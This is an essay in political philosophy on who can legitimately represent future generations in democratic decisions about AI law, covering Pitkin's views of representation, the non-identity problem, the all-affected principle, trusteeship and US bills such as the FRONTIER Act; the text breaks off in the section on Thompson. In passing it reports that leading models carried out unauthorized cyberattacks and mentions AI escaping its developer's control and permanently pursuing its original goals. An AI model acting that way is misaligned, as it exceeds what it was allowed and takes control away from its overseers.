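# Who Legitimately Represents Future Generations in Democratic Decisions About AI

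## What representation means and why AI raises the question for future people

Political representation means that some people speak and act for others in public decisions. In a democracy, this happens mostly through elections, in which the voters of a district choose a legislator and can choose someone else next time. The people who live under a law are therefore roughly the same people who chose its makers. With laws on artificial intelligence (AI), the two groups can differ greatly. Suppose a legislature votes on whether companies must show that a powerful AI system is safe before they release it. If opponents of the law are right, passing it delays medicines that people born in 2060 would have used. If its supporters are right, rejecting it raises the chance of a catastrophe after which few or no people are born in 2060. Either way, much of the gain or loss falls on people who cannot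 vote for the legislators making the decision.

"Future generations" here means people who will be born after today's decisions are made. *Considering Future Generations in Democratic Governance* (Tasaki and Kameyama, 2024) also applies the phrase to today's young people. But living children need separate treatment, because a ten-year-old can already speak and protest and will be able to vote in about eight years, while someone born in 2060 will have had no say in a law passed in 2027.

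### Four views of representation

Most modern work on representation starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book *The Concept of Representation*. In her simplest formulation, to represent is to "make present again". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the four views she distinguished: formalistic, descriptive, symbolic and substantive.

On the formalistic view, representation depends on how a representative got the position and who can take it away. Authorization is the process by which someone gains the standing to act for others. A patient who signs a form naming her daughter to speak to the doctors has authorized the daughter. Accountability is the duty to explain one's conduct to others, together with their power to sanction or replace a representative who fails them. The treasurer of a tennis club is accountable because she has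 to take the members through the books every year and they can elect another treasurer. Of the four views, only the formalistic one includes no standard for how well a representative does the job.

Unborn people can neither authorize a representative nor question one in person. Taken strictly, the formalistic view requires people to choose their representative, so nobody alive could represent people who do not yet exist. Some accountability is still possible. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, separates giving an account from sanctions for wrongdoing. Her example of pure account-giving is the written opinion of the US Supreme Court, a one-way explanation by the judges. Legislators who vote on AI could likewise explain their votes in writing to the people of 2090, who will be able to read the reasons but not remove the legislators from office.

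In descriptive representation, the representative shares the looks, interests or experiences of the represented, and is judged by how closely they match. The nearest available match for future people is probably the youngest adults. In *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy mentions the idea that younger cohorts might share enough interests with the unborn to stand in for them. Nobody can check this, though, because the people being represented don't exist yet. A 25-year-old today has a longer stake in the century than a 70-year-old, but may have very little else in common with someone born in 2150.

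Symbolic representation depends on whether the people represented accept the symbol. A flag, for example, stands for a country because people accept that it does. A parliamentary committee could keep an empty chair to represent future generations, and the chair might change how members talk. But only the people in the room could accept it as a symbol, because future generations don't exist yet.

That leaves substantive representation, which means advancing policies that serve the interests of the represented. Some theorists identify interests with the preferences that constituents express, and others appeal to objective standards. Future people have expressed no preferences, so only objective standards remain. This is the most promising of Pitkin's views for the unborn, since one person can look after another's interests without their vote. But it requires knowing what those interests are,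 and such knowledge is scarce. Santos Campos, in *Intergenerational justice*, grants that some needs are easy to predict, such as access to basic goods, but adds that the living have no idea what future people will think of the way they were treated. González-Ricoy points out that future people will also disagree among themselves. One generation might want machines to run its hospitals and courts, and the next might want them removed. The only interests that anyone can confidently assert on their behalf are therefore rather general: being alive, having basic goods, and being free to change what their ancestors settled.

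Pitkin thought representation was a paradoxical concept because her four views of it can require contradictory things of the same representative. They can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether someone represents future people. For example, a scientist might serve future people very well without any authorization, while a properly appointed commissioner for future generations serves them badly.

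Democratic legitimacy is separate from all four. It gives a decision or an office a rightful claim to be accepted, even by those who disagree with it. For example, a resident who votes against a library tax and loses the referendum treats the result as legitimate if she pays because the vote was fair. Legitimacy usually comes from consent and participation, and Santos Campos observes that both are absent for future people. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for public participation partly on the grounds that decisions affecting the public should include input from the people affected, a version of what theorists call the all-affected principle. The paper is about citizens alive now, but the principle, read literally, covers everyone a decision affects, and an AI law might affect people for centuries.

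A law imposed for the sake of the unborn, against the wishes of most living voters, would also have a weak claim to the obedience of the people living under it.

### Presentism and the record of democracies

Even where representatives care about the future, democratic politics may push them to put the present first. Thompson (2010), in *Representing Future Generations*, called this tendency presentism, a bias in the laws that favours living people over future ones. Ogami (2024), in *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism*, collected the usual explanations for it and compared them with the findings of 57 empirical and experimental studies.

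One explanation is the short electoral term. A politician who faces voters in two years prefers benefits that arrive before then, and has little reason to pay now for a programme that the next government may cancel. Organized interests add to the pressure when a policy would soon cost them money, as fossil fuel companies have done on climate. Future people are also absent, so they cannot vote, campaign or protest.

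Scholars disagree about why voters are impatient. Thompson attributes it to a natural human preference for the immediate over the distant. Jonathan Boston and Graham Smith, whom Ogami cites, think uncertainty matters more, because voters doubt that the policy will work or that the government will keep its promise. The difference matters for AI because better evidence about AI risk could move voters who doubt the forecasts, but it will not do much to move voters who simply care less about 2060.

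The evidence on elections is more mixed than the theory suggests. A study of 125 countries found that ruling parties produce fewer new environmental laws and regulations in the year before a legislative election. Another found that democracies pass more climate laws than non-democracies on average, but noticeably fewer in election years. But a study of the US House found members of both parties more likely to vote for environmental measures when an election was near, and research on Canadian local politicians found no sign that an approaching election discouraged them from investing in infrastructure. Ogami concludes that a coming election does not by itself discourage long-term policy. Politicians with safe seats find it easier to impose burdens now for benefits later, as do governments that share power with the opposition or bargain regularly with employers and unions. Much of this research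 concerns climate, pensions and public investment, and we can only guess how far it applies to AI.

Autocracies look after the future worse than democracies on several measures, even though they have no electoral cycle to distract them. González-Ricoy reports that democracies do better on forest preservation, sustainable public finances and early childhood education. The broadest comparison comes from the Intergenerational Solidarity Index, which *Doing Justice to the Future* introduced. It combines nine national statistics, including forest loss, low-carbon energy, savings, wealth inequality, child mortality and the number of pupils per primary teacher. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) reports that in a later update by Roman Krznaric and Jamie McQuilkin, 21 of the 25 highest-scoring countries are democracies and 21 of the 25 lowest-scoring are autocracies.

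This is only a correlation, and a fairly loose one. Democracies tend to be richer, and a rich country can afford more teachers whether or not anyone there is thinking about future generations. The index is meant to capture investments and sacrifices intended to benefit future generations, but national statistics like these measure outcomes rather than intentions. Still, the correlation counts against the idea that the future would be safer with rulers who never face an election. It is also compatible with presentism, since democracies can neglect future people and still neglect them less than autocracies do.

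### The AI decisions at stake

The decisions that matter most here are what safety duties to place on developers, whether national law should override state or regional law, and how governments use AI. All three were unresolved in the United States at the end of 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In November, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Senator Chris Van Hollen, then running for Senate majority leader, wrote that the American people, not a small handful of tech leaders, should decide how AI is developed and governed (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*), but neither group includes people not yet born.

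The FRONTIER Act, a bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would set safety rules for AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Representative Trahan's office, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and submit to a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside body to judge whether their precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 90 days at a time under a final order.

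The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model contributes to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, such as the model escaping its developer's control. Human extinction would easily pass that threshold, but a gradual transfer of power to a small group would not if it caused no deaths or property damage, however long it lasted. That is a significant omission for future people, although a legislator might reply that a statute needs harms that an auditor can measure.

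The same bill would stop states from placing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. It is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Supporters of one national rule argue that it would spare developers from having to satisfy many different ones, while opponents argue that a weak national rule would remove stronger state ones. By November Trahan was proposing a compromise, "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An earlier draft from the same two members had a three-year limit on its override clause, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted. Such an expiry date matters to future people because it forces legislators to revisit the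 question.

Governments use AI for tasks ranging from sorting benefit claims to surveillance. The FRONTIER Act would leave states free to set rules for the AI they buy and use themselves. The next government can fix a clumsy benefits system, but surveillance is more worrying because it could help a government stay in power permanently.

Future people can repeal most bad laws they inherit, but they might be unable to undo some outcomes of AI policy. Barrett and Schmidt (2022), in *Longtermist political philosophy*, list AI among the possible causes of human extinction or of a collapse from which civilization never recovers. They also discuss lock-in, an outcome that later people could not reverse. For example, a very powerful AI system might keep pursuing whatever goals it started with, or a dictator might use AI-driven surveillance to hold on to power for a very long time. Barrett and Schmidt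 present these as scenarios, not forecasts. Part of the worry has become more concrete since they wrote. The Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026), reported that leading models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, though such attacks fall far short of a permanent loss of control. In a November 2026 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper warned of "even more massive concentrations of wealth" and of consequences "both profound and irreversible" (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

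The same letter describes AI's potential for scientific breakthroughs in medicine and agriculture, and future people have as large a stake in these as in the dangers. A cure or a drought-resistant crop can benefit everyone born after its discovery. A law that delays the discovery by ten years denies it to people who die in those years, including some born during them, and may leave their children poorer. AI could also reduce other threats to the long-term future, for instance by speeding up vaccine development in a pandemic. Restrictions can also become entrenched, and a ban that later legislatures could not lift would harm future people if the technology would have benefited them. So a person who sincerely speaks for future generations could support or oppose an AI bill, depending on how likely they think catastrophe is and how much benefit they expect from the technology.

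Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can represent people who do not exist yet, partly because of the non-identity problem, the puzzle that a policy which changes who is born seems to harm none of the people born because of it. If future people can be represented, the next questions are who may represent them and through which institutions. Legislators are the obvious choice, but unelected advocates also claim the role, and donors worried about AI have backed candidates far from where they live, as in a New York primary in 2026. Finland, Wales, Singapore and Uruguay have experimented with bodies meant to represent future generations.

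## Whether people who do not yet exist can be represented

Representing people requires more than considering their interests. A representative has to speak in the name of particular people and owe it to them to do so properly. A town council that puts handrails on a steep path for tourists has considered their interests but has not represented them, because no councillor has the job of arguing for tourists, and no tourist could complain that a councillor had done that job badly. Philosophers who doubt that anyone can represent the unborn usually still think that legislators should consider how the unborn will fare. There are four main objections to the claim that the unborn can also be represented.

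### Non-existence

The objection from non-existence has three premises:

1. Representation is a relation between a representative and the people represented.
2. A relation can hold only between parties that both exist.
3. People who will be born in 2090 do not exist now.

So nobody can represent them now.

The claim that both parties to a relation must exist at the same time is doubtful, since a woman can be the great-granddaughter of a man who died before her birth. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, the philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö discusses two legal examples from a 1983 essay by Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren. Lawyers often act for dead clients, and trustees look after money for descendants not yet born. Tännsjö doesn't think this carries over to democratic politics, where constituents are meant to hold their representatives responsible.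 His objection concerns accountability, and it would remain even if everyone agreed that relations can hold between people who live at different times.

People can have duties to those who are not yet born. Suppose someone hides a can of poisoned food in a remote spot, and a hiker finds it 150 years later, eats the food and dies. The poisoner killed the hiker, even though the hiker did not exist when the poisoner hid the can. González-Ricoy argues on the Blog of the APA that future people have no rights today but will have them once they are born, and that the living therefore already have a duty not to violate those rights.

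André Santos Campos (2020) makes a subtler version of the objection in *Representing the Future*. In his view, an election matches a politician to interests that voters already had, but it also turns a crowd of residents into a constituency with its own political voice and with claims against the person it elected. Someone who declares themselves the representative of the unborn invents the constituency alone and announces a duty to it that the constituency can never enforce. Campos worries that anything could get a representative in this way.

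Campos counts babies among the represented, even though a newborn, like a person who does not yet exist, cannot demand that anyone fulfill a duty to her. But doctors and courts can see how the baby is doing, and she may sue when she grows up. If representation has to create a two-sided political bond, as Campos thinks, then the objection that people who do not yet exist cannot be represented succeeds. That objection does not rule out a living person having a duty to argue for people who come later.

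### Non-identity

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains a harder objection, which starts from the fact that every person grows from a particular egg and sperm. If a couple conceives a month later than they otherwise would have, they have a different child.

Suppose a country has to choose in 2027 between two AI policies. Under Fast, companies may deploy AI as quickly as they like, and living standards rise for a century. Under Slow, companies must wait for safety tests, and growth is lower. The choice affects which jobs exist and which cities people move to, and therefore who meets whom. Even couples who would have married under either policy conceive at different times, and so have different children. The differences spread with each generation. Parfit thought it plausible that after three centuries, nobody living in a community would have been born if it had chosen the other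 policy.

Now suppose the country chooses Fast, and by 2330 this has led to a poor and closely watched society in which life is still worth living. Call one of its members Ana. The argument about her runs as follows:

1. A policy harms Ana only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.
2. Without Fast, Ana would never have existed.
3. Ana's life is worth living, so Fast has not left her worse off than if she had never existed.

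So Fast has not harmed Ana or anyone else alive in 2330. The country seems to have made the future worse without harming anybody in it.

Crespi (2011) starts from the disposal of radioactive waste and concludes that, on conventional ethical premises, the living have no obligations to generations so distant that present choices will have changed the identity of every member. Those people would endorse whatever policy we had chosen, because they would not exist without it.

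Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, imagines representatives of future people voting on whether to deplete natural resources or conserve them. Whichever way they vote, the people born later will owe their existence to the decision, so the representatives will have served their constituents. If every vote serves future people's interests, those interests give representatives no guidance on how to vote.

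The problem builds up over time, though. A baby due three months after the vote will be the same baby whichever way the vote goes. Tännsjö calls such people "necessary" relative to a decision, and he accepts that there are many of them in the short run. If AI causes serious harm in the 2030s, some of its victims will be people born after the vote who would have existed whatever its result, and Parfit's argument gives no reason to ignore them.

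González-Ricoy thinks most philosophers probably believe the problem can be overcome for the more distant future. One popular solution is to assign rights to future people as a type, whoever they turn out to be, rather than as particular individuals. Herstein (2012) considers whether groups, individuals or types are what matters morally in future generations. He rejects groups and questions whether future individuals could hold rights. On the type view, a representative speaks for whoever lives in the country in 2330 and asks how the residents would fare under each policy. She can say that Fast is worse because the residents would be poorer and less free, even though different people would live there under the other policy. Hospital planners similarly design wards without knowing who the patients will be.

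Tännsjö thinks this fails. Everyone alive in 2330 has reason to be glad that the country chose Fast, provided their lives are worth living. He finds it hard to believe that they share a common interest in the opposite choice when none of them has that interest individually. The hospital comparison does little to answer him, since the patients would exist whatever the ward looked like.

Some philosophers reply with a different account of harm, on which we harm a person if we cause her to exist below a certain minimum, whatever the alternative was. On this account, Ana has a complaint if Fast leaves her without basic liberties, even though she would not otherwise have existed. A representative could defend that minimum on her behalf, but could not object on this ground to choices that keep everyone above it. Most advocates for future generations want more than this, but it covers the worst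 cases of lock-in, such as a permanent surveillance state. It also identifies a particular person who has been wronged, which the type view struggles to do.

### Ignorance of what they will want

A representative has to act on what people want or on what is good for them, and both are largely unknown for people in 2150. Anyone who claims to represent them therefore seems to be offering only personal opinions. González-Ricoy reports that the philosopher Anja Karnein has a similar worry, that representatives of future people may use the role to further their own agenda because future people cannot contradict them.

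Zwarthoed replies that bodily needs will stay the same, and that the next generation's values are partly predictable because people alive today shape them through education and institutions.

The point about bodily needs is sound, but it settles few questions about AI. Someone who knows that people in 2150 will need clean water still doesn't know whether they would want their ancestors to have licensed large AI models. Shaping values is a more serious problem. If a government uses AI to bring up children who approve of the government, their approval will not prove anything, even though it will be easy to predict.

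Legislators often know little about what even their living constituents want. Few voters in any district have a view on audit rules for AI developers, but their member of Congress still has to vote on the rules. Living voters can write to complain afterwards, and a good representative learns from it, but people in 2150 can't correct today's guesses about what they will want.

### The impossibility of authorization

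The last objection comes from the strict formalistic view: the unborn can neither authorize anyone nor call anyone to account, so nobody represents them.

The usual reply is that authorization can come from someone other than the person represented. When a child's parents die, a court can appoint a guardian, who represents the child even though the child had no part in the choice. Campos rejects a similar defence of proxies for future people. He argues that the proxy represents the present interests of the existing political system, because that system appoints the proxy and writes the proxy's duties. This inference seems hasty, since a court also writes the guardian's duties and the guardian still works for the child.

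Accountability is more difficult. Zwarthoed borrows Jane Mansbridge's distinction between two ways of keeping representatives honest. In the sanction model, constituents watch their representative and punish failures. In the selection model, they focus on choosing someone who already has the right motives, and then watch less closely. People choose judges and nannies largely this way. Future people cannot punish anyone, but the living could select representatives for them with great care. These representatives would act as trustees, a role Thompson also recommends, and would follow their own judgement instead of instructions.

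However, the nanny is a weaker example than it looks, because parents see the child every evening and can dismiss a careless nanny. Careful selection usually works alongside some way of discovering mistakes. If we choose the wrong representatives for people in 2150, the evidence will appear only after everyone involved has died.

Having living people select representatives for future people also poses a puzzle, which Zwarthoed takes from Jensen. If living people care too little about the future, we can't trust them to choose its representatives. If they already care enough, legislators can take future interests into account without special representatives. Jensen named the puzzle after Baron Münchhausen, the fictional nobleman who pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. Zwarthoed answers that hearing someone argue for future people may change what the listeners care about. People can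 also care about the future and still give in to pressure. A worker who signs up for automatic pension deductions cares about her old age but knows she would otherwise spend the money. A legislature might appoint someone to object to its own short-sightedness for the same reason.

### Campos's route through children

Campos concludes that future persons cannot be politically represented. But he thinks ordinary representative government can serve many of their interests, provided it represents children.

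He requires that the represented exist, be human, have interests reasonably relevant to politics, and be able to hold rights or duties within the representative relationship. Companies, which are not human, and future generations, which do not yet exist, can therefore have lobbyists but not representatives in his sense. Children meet all four conditions, even though they can't vote. The law applies to them, and they have rights as citizens, which others can exercise for them until they grow up.

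Protecting the interests of living children can also protect people who are not yet born. A girl born today has a present interest in growing up healthy and educated, and in reaching eighteen as a full citizen. A child born just before her eighteenth birthday will have the same kinds of interests. A government that protects the conditions the girl needs until she is eighteen will therefore tend to protect what the second child needs at birth, even if no one represents that child. Because generations overlap continuously, this can repeat with each new generation.

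Representing future people through today's children works better for AI than for nuclear waste. A child born in 2026 will be 74 in 2100, and many of the outcomes people fear from AI, and many of the cures they hope for, would arrive within her lifetime. A legislator who considered her whole life would look much further ahead than most legislators do. But the approach only works when today's children and later generations have the same interests. If a policy is good for everyone alive until 2110 and disastrous afterwards, today's children have little reason to oppose it for their own sake. The children of 2090 would have a reason, but by then it might be too late to change the policy.

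Campos does not propose giving children the vote as a substitute for the votes of the unborn. He cites evidence that young adults think more in terms of urgency and take more risks than older adults. Letting parents vote on their children's behalf would simply give parents of large families more influence.

### Setälä on misrepresentation and neglect

In *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, Setälä (2024) does not go as far as Campos. She thinks people can make representative claims for future generations, meaning public statements of what those generations' concerns or interests might be, and that justice between generations calls for such claims. But she expects the representation to remain inadequate, for two reasons that need different remedies.

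One problem is misrepresentation, which comes from poor knowledge or poor judgement about future interests. If a politician claims to speak for nurses, nurses can dispute the claim. Setälä calls this kind of scrutiny discursive accountability, and it is missing when a claim concerns people in 2150. An AI company can say that people in 2150 would have wanted cures as soon as possible, and a campaigner can say that they would have wanted a moratorium. People alive today can question the forecasts behind both claims, but nobody can settle the matter by asking the people concerned.

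The other is negligence, which is a problem of motivation. Legislators may leave future interests off the agenda or fail to find out a policy's long-term effects. They may also be persuaded by the case for protecting future people but vote against it because doing so would burden an interest group or a majority of voters. Setälä adds that future victims have no names or faces, so they appear in debates as statistics, which arouse less sympathy than identifiable people do.

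Better information could therefore improve what legislators say about future people without changing how they vote. She thinks well-designed public deliberation can correct many misrepresentations but is less sure that it can overcome negligence, especially when benefiting future people means a loss for people alive today. Her explanation is persuasive for AI safety rules that impose burdens now. It is less persuasive where living people also fear the catastrophe, because protecting living people then gives legislators a motive to act.

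### Being affected and being subject

Whether anyone can represent future people is a separate question from whether democracy requires it. Lawrence and Reder (2025), in *The Democratic Ideal and Its Normative Value for Future Generations*, argue that it does, because they find the all-affected principle in most, if not all, theories of democracy. On this argument, if AI laws affect the unborn, someone should act as their proxy.

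Tännsjö raises a problem for the same principle, that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. If political decisions affect future people, who cannot be included, then the principle is wrong, or at best utopian. He solves this by denying that we affect people in the distant future. By Parfit's reasoning, our decisions don't make their lives better or worse than those same people's lives would otherwise have been. This lets Tännsjö keep the principle, but it no longer supports the conclusion that Lawrence and Reder want.

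Many theorists think the all-affected principle includes too many people. Robert Goodin's version, which Zwarthoed quotes, covers everyone with interests that any possible decision under any possible agenda would probably affect, which is close to everyone, everywhere, at all times. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that Goodin's expansive reading is the only coherent one, and that it defeats the principle's original purpose of working out where to draw the boundaries of a democracy.

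The main rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives a say only to people who are subject to a law or coerced by it. If Canada permits a factory whose smoke drifts into the United States, Americans downwind are affected but don't have to obey Canadian law, so they would have a say in the permit only under the all-affected principle. Campos's conditions bring him close to the all-subjected principle, since he requires the represented to be people to whom the law is addressed.

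Barrett and Schmidt report the political theorist Ludvig Beckman's argument that present governments can't rule future people, because future people can repeal or amend the laws they inherit. In *Democratic Legitimacy, Institutions for Future Generations and the Problem of Constitutional Power* (2023), Beckman also denies that democratic legitimacy necessarily requires including future people in today's decisions. Barrett and Schmidt cite Tyler John for the opposing view that whatever makes rulers answerable to living people, such as coercion or domination, also exists between generations.

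Beckman's argument holds for ordinary AI legislation, which later voters can repeal, but not for lock-in. If a government used AI surveillance to make itself impossible to remove, people born under it would be subject to a decision that was made before their birth and that they could not reverse. The all-subjected principle would then support giving them some protection now, even though it excludes them from most decisions.

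*Democratic Representation, Environmental Justice, and Future People* reaches a similar result by treating democracy as taking turns at governing and being governed. Anyone who accepts a turn in power accepts in principle that others will govern afterwards, including people not yet born. Future people therefore have a claim to have something left to decide when their turn comes, even if they have no claim to vote in 2027.

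### The arithmetic of equal votes

Suppose future people should have a say today, and each should count as much as a living person. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whose estimate Barrett and Schmidt cite, put the expected number of future people at 10¹⁴ if humanity stays on Earth. That is about 10,000 for every person now alive, so the living would have about 0.01% of the votes.

Greaves and MacAskill regard 10¹⁴ future people as a lower bound. Their figures run from 10¹⁸ to 10⁴⁵ once they allow for small chances that humans settle other star systems or that future sentient life is digital. Barrett and Schmidt advise heavy scepticism about all such estimates. The problem doesn't depend on them. If the estimate of 10,000 future people for each living one were a thousand times too high, there would still be ten, and the living would have about 9% of the vote.

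Tännsjö thinks the best version of the all-affected principle would instead weight votes by how much each person stands to gain or lose. If a future person's average stake is a fraction *w* of a living person's, and there are 10,000 future people for each living one, the living get a share of 1 / (1 + 10,000*w*). Future people have almost no stake in next year's parking charges, so the living would decide those. But if *w* is one in a thousand, the living get only 9%, and they reach half only when *w* falls to one in 10,000. It is hard to argue that the average stake is that small in a decision that might determine the whole future of AI.

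Campos sees the prospect of a permanent supermajority for the unborn as a reason to think equal representation across time is unworkable. A more practical objection is that people born in 2400 would not cast any of these votes. Living officials would, so a scheme meant to extend equality to the unborn would give a few living people 99.99% of the power.

Generations can be equal without sharing the votes in each year's decisions. The people alive in 2126 will make all the decisions that year, and the voters of 2026 will have no vote. If each generation governs in its turn, the living can have the whole vote today without treating anyone as an inferior. It becomes unfair when they use that vote to settle something that later voters can't reopen. The large number of future people is therefore a strong reason for legislators to consider the future, but it does not justify a proportional share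 of seats. It may also be a reason to give someone the power to delay or block irreversible decisions, a possibility that Zwarthoed raises.

### Extinction and the people who are never born

Read literally, both principles imply that a decision that lets AI cause human extinction is less wrong than one that slightly harms future people. Suppose a legislature votes down a safety law in 2027, and an AI system that the law would have stopped kills everyone in 2040. Nobody is alive in 2090, so there is no one in that year whose interests the vote affected or who was subject to it. As Tännsjö observes, if there are no people, there is no protest. If the vote had only left people somewhat poorer in 2090, billions of them could have claimed that they should have had a say.

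One response is to count possible people, meaning everyone who would have lived if the decision had gone the other way. Their representatives would vote overwhelmingly against extinction. Tännsjö explores where this idea leads. Suppose the choice is between ten billion very happy people and eleven billion different people whose lives are barely worth living. With one vote each, the eleven billion win, which seems wrong. Weighting votes by stakes fixes that case. If a very happy life is worth 100 units and a life barely worth living is worth 1, the totals are 1,000 billion against 11 billion. But if the second population grows to two trillion, it wins by 2,000 billion to 1,000 billion. Parfit used the term "repugnant conclusion" for this sort of result, in which a huge population of lives barely worth living can beat a smaller population of excellent ones.

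Tännsjö is a total utilitarian, someone who wants the greatest possible sum of well-being, so he accepts the repugnant conclusion. Even he finds the idea of representing possible people too fanciful. A legislature that tried to do so would owe representation to every child any couple might have had, and would have to treat a fall in the birth rate as mass disenfranchisement.

The simplest response is that extinction would kill everyone alive. Living adults and children are affected by the decision and subject to it, and the adults in democracies can vote. Barrett and Schmidt suggest that governments may be able to use this ground to justify action against extinction risks in terms all reasonable citizens could accept, without appealing to distant generations. The argument is strong for AI because the catastrophes that people fear most could happen within decades. It also doesn't require solving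 the non-identity problem, since children alive today already have an interest in not being killed as young adults.

Even so, the living might accept a gamble that looks much worse once future generations are considered. A 75-year-old with an incurable disease could reasonably accept a small chance of catastrophe in return for faster medical research. If enough voters were in a similar position, a policy could serve the living rather well and still pose an intolerable risk to everything that might come after them. The argument also barely applies to an extinction in 2200, when everyone alive today will be dead.

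A third response is that extinction would be bad in itself, or bad because of the good lives it would prevent, even if it wronged nobody. Philosophers call this impersonal value. Tännsjö takes this view and thinks it changes what democracy is for. If votes only add up people's interests, no vote can represent a loss that nobody suffers, but voting can also be a way to find the right answer to a moral question. He appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that when voters are on average more likely than not to be right, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. For example, if each voter independently has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. By the same theorem, if presentism pulls the average voter below 50%, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

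Impersonal value is also controversial. Barrett and Schmidt note that on some views in population ethics, extinction would be neutral apart from its effects on people now alive, and on others it would be good. Someone who campaigns against extinction because of the lives that would otherwise follow is defending a contested moral view, much as someone might campaign to save a rainforest for its own sake. Even if voters find that view convincing, holding it doesn't make the campaigner anyone's representative.

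## Trustees who decide for future people

People born in 2090 cannot tell anyone how to vote in 2027, so their representative has to be a trustee, who follows her own judgement, rather than a delegate, who carries out the instructions of the people she represents.

### Burke and the voters of Bristol

The best-known defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, given in November 1774 to the voters who had just elected him to Parliament. Burke argued that a representative owes voters "not his industry only, but his judgment", and betrays them if he gives it up to please them. He accepted that their wishes should have great weight and that a representative should put their interest before his own, but he rejected his colleague's view that a member's will should be subservient to theirs.

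Burke thought lawmaking depends on weighing arguments, so it makes little sense for some people to hear the arguments when others, perhaps three hundred miles away, have already decided. He also thought Parliament should serve the whole nation, and that the member for Bristol should therefore oppose Bristol's wishes if they were plainly bad for everyone else.

His point about hearing the arguments applies well to AI. A legislator who has spent a month questioning engineers about whether anyone can shut down a particular system knows things her voters did not know when they elected her.

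Burke's voters could still get rid of him. According to the editor's note in *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, he went against their wishes on several issues and caused so much discontent that he could not win in 1780, though the editor thinks he may well have been right on those issues. He withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham.

### What the word "trustee" runs together

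The contrast between trustees and delegates combines three independent choices. *Representation Rethought* (Rehfeld 2009) separates a representative's aims (whose good she pursues), her source of judgement (who decides what that good requires) and her responsiveness (how much the threat of losing her job affects her). With two options for each, there are eight types of representative instead of two. Burke pursued the nation's good by his own judgement and did not let the next election change his mind. Another legislator might rely just as firmly on her own judgement but care only about her district.

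Someone who represents people in 2090 can aim to do what is good for them, but she cannot consult their judgement and they cannot punish her. Living people could instead tell her what they think future people will need, and vote her out if she ignores them. An elected senator who cares about 2090 is answerable to voters in this way, while a commissioner who serves a fixed term and does not face election is much freer to use her own judgement.

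Mansbridge would drop the word "trustee". In *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, Mansbridge (2005) objects that it suggests a class of wiser people who ought to rule the rest, and notes that people often set up financial trusts on the assumption that the beneficiary should never get hold of the money. In *Clarifying the Concept of Representation*, a reply to Rehfeld, Mansbridge (2011) proposes replacing the trustee with the selection model, which Zwarthoed borrows. Mansbridge (2003) had called this gyroscopic representation in *Rethinking Representation*. The representative keeps to her own course, as a gyroscope does, so voters influence the legislature by electing her and don't need to change her behaviour afterwards.

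Mansbridge bases her case partly on a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, in which people solved puzzles in three sessions and one group was paid in the second. In the third session, with the experimenter out of the room, that group did fewer puzzles than people who had never been paid. Mansbridge concludes that tight control can drive out the wish to do a job well. The experiment is weak evidence about legislators, though, because lobbyists may press them to act against the public interest, and the puzzle-solvers faced no similar pressure to do their task badly.

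The selection model suits AI policy in some ways. Mansbridge (2008), in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, argues that it is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and have to act flexibly. All three conditions apply to a legislator dealing with AI, which may look quite different by the end of her term. Voters who care about people living in 2090 could therefore elect a candidate who has long shared that concern, and then give her wide discretion.

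But Mansbridge also requires that voters can keep or remove their representative fairly easily. This makes her model democratic, and people in 2090 can do neither. Her model describes how living voters might choose someone who cares about future people. That person's relationship with future people is still unequal in the way that "trustee" implies, because one side makes all the decisions. Some version of the trustee is therefore the only model left for people who can give no instructions.

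### A trust without a court

Suppose a woman sets up a legal trust that leaves a house to grandchildren who have not been born yet. In *Representation*, Brito Vieira and Runciman (2008) distinguish four parties to such a trust: the woman who set it up; the trustee, who holds the house for now; outsiders who deal with the trustee, such as a tenant; and the grandchildren, who will benefit. If the trustee sells the house to his brother for half its value, a grandchild can sue him when she grows up, and a guardian can sue on her behalf before then.

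Courts can enforce a property trust, but no court oversees a politician who calls herself a trustee for future generations. Brito Vieira and Runciman identify three difficulties with extending trusteeship from property to interests. First, everyone can agree that a trust contains a house, but people disagree about what someone's interests are. Second, a homeowner can appoint a trustee because she owns the house, but nobody owns the interests of people in 2090, so it is unclear who has the right to appoint a trustee for them. Third, without legal enforcement, little prevents a trustee from ignoring the beneficiaries. Brito Vieira and Runciman conclude that political trusteeship can only be a metaphor, but they still think that representing future generations will have to rely on something like it.

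### Thompson's democratic trusteeship

Thompson responds to these difficulties by giving the trustee a much smaller job. He starts from the idea behind the all-subjected principle, that people bound by a law should have a voice in making it. Future citizens cannot have a voice in making today's laws.

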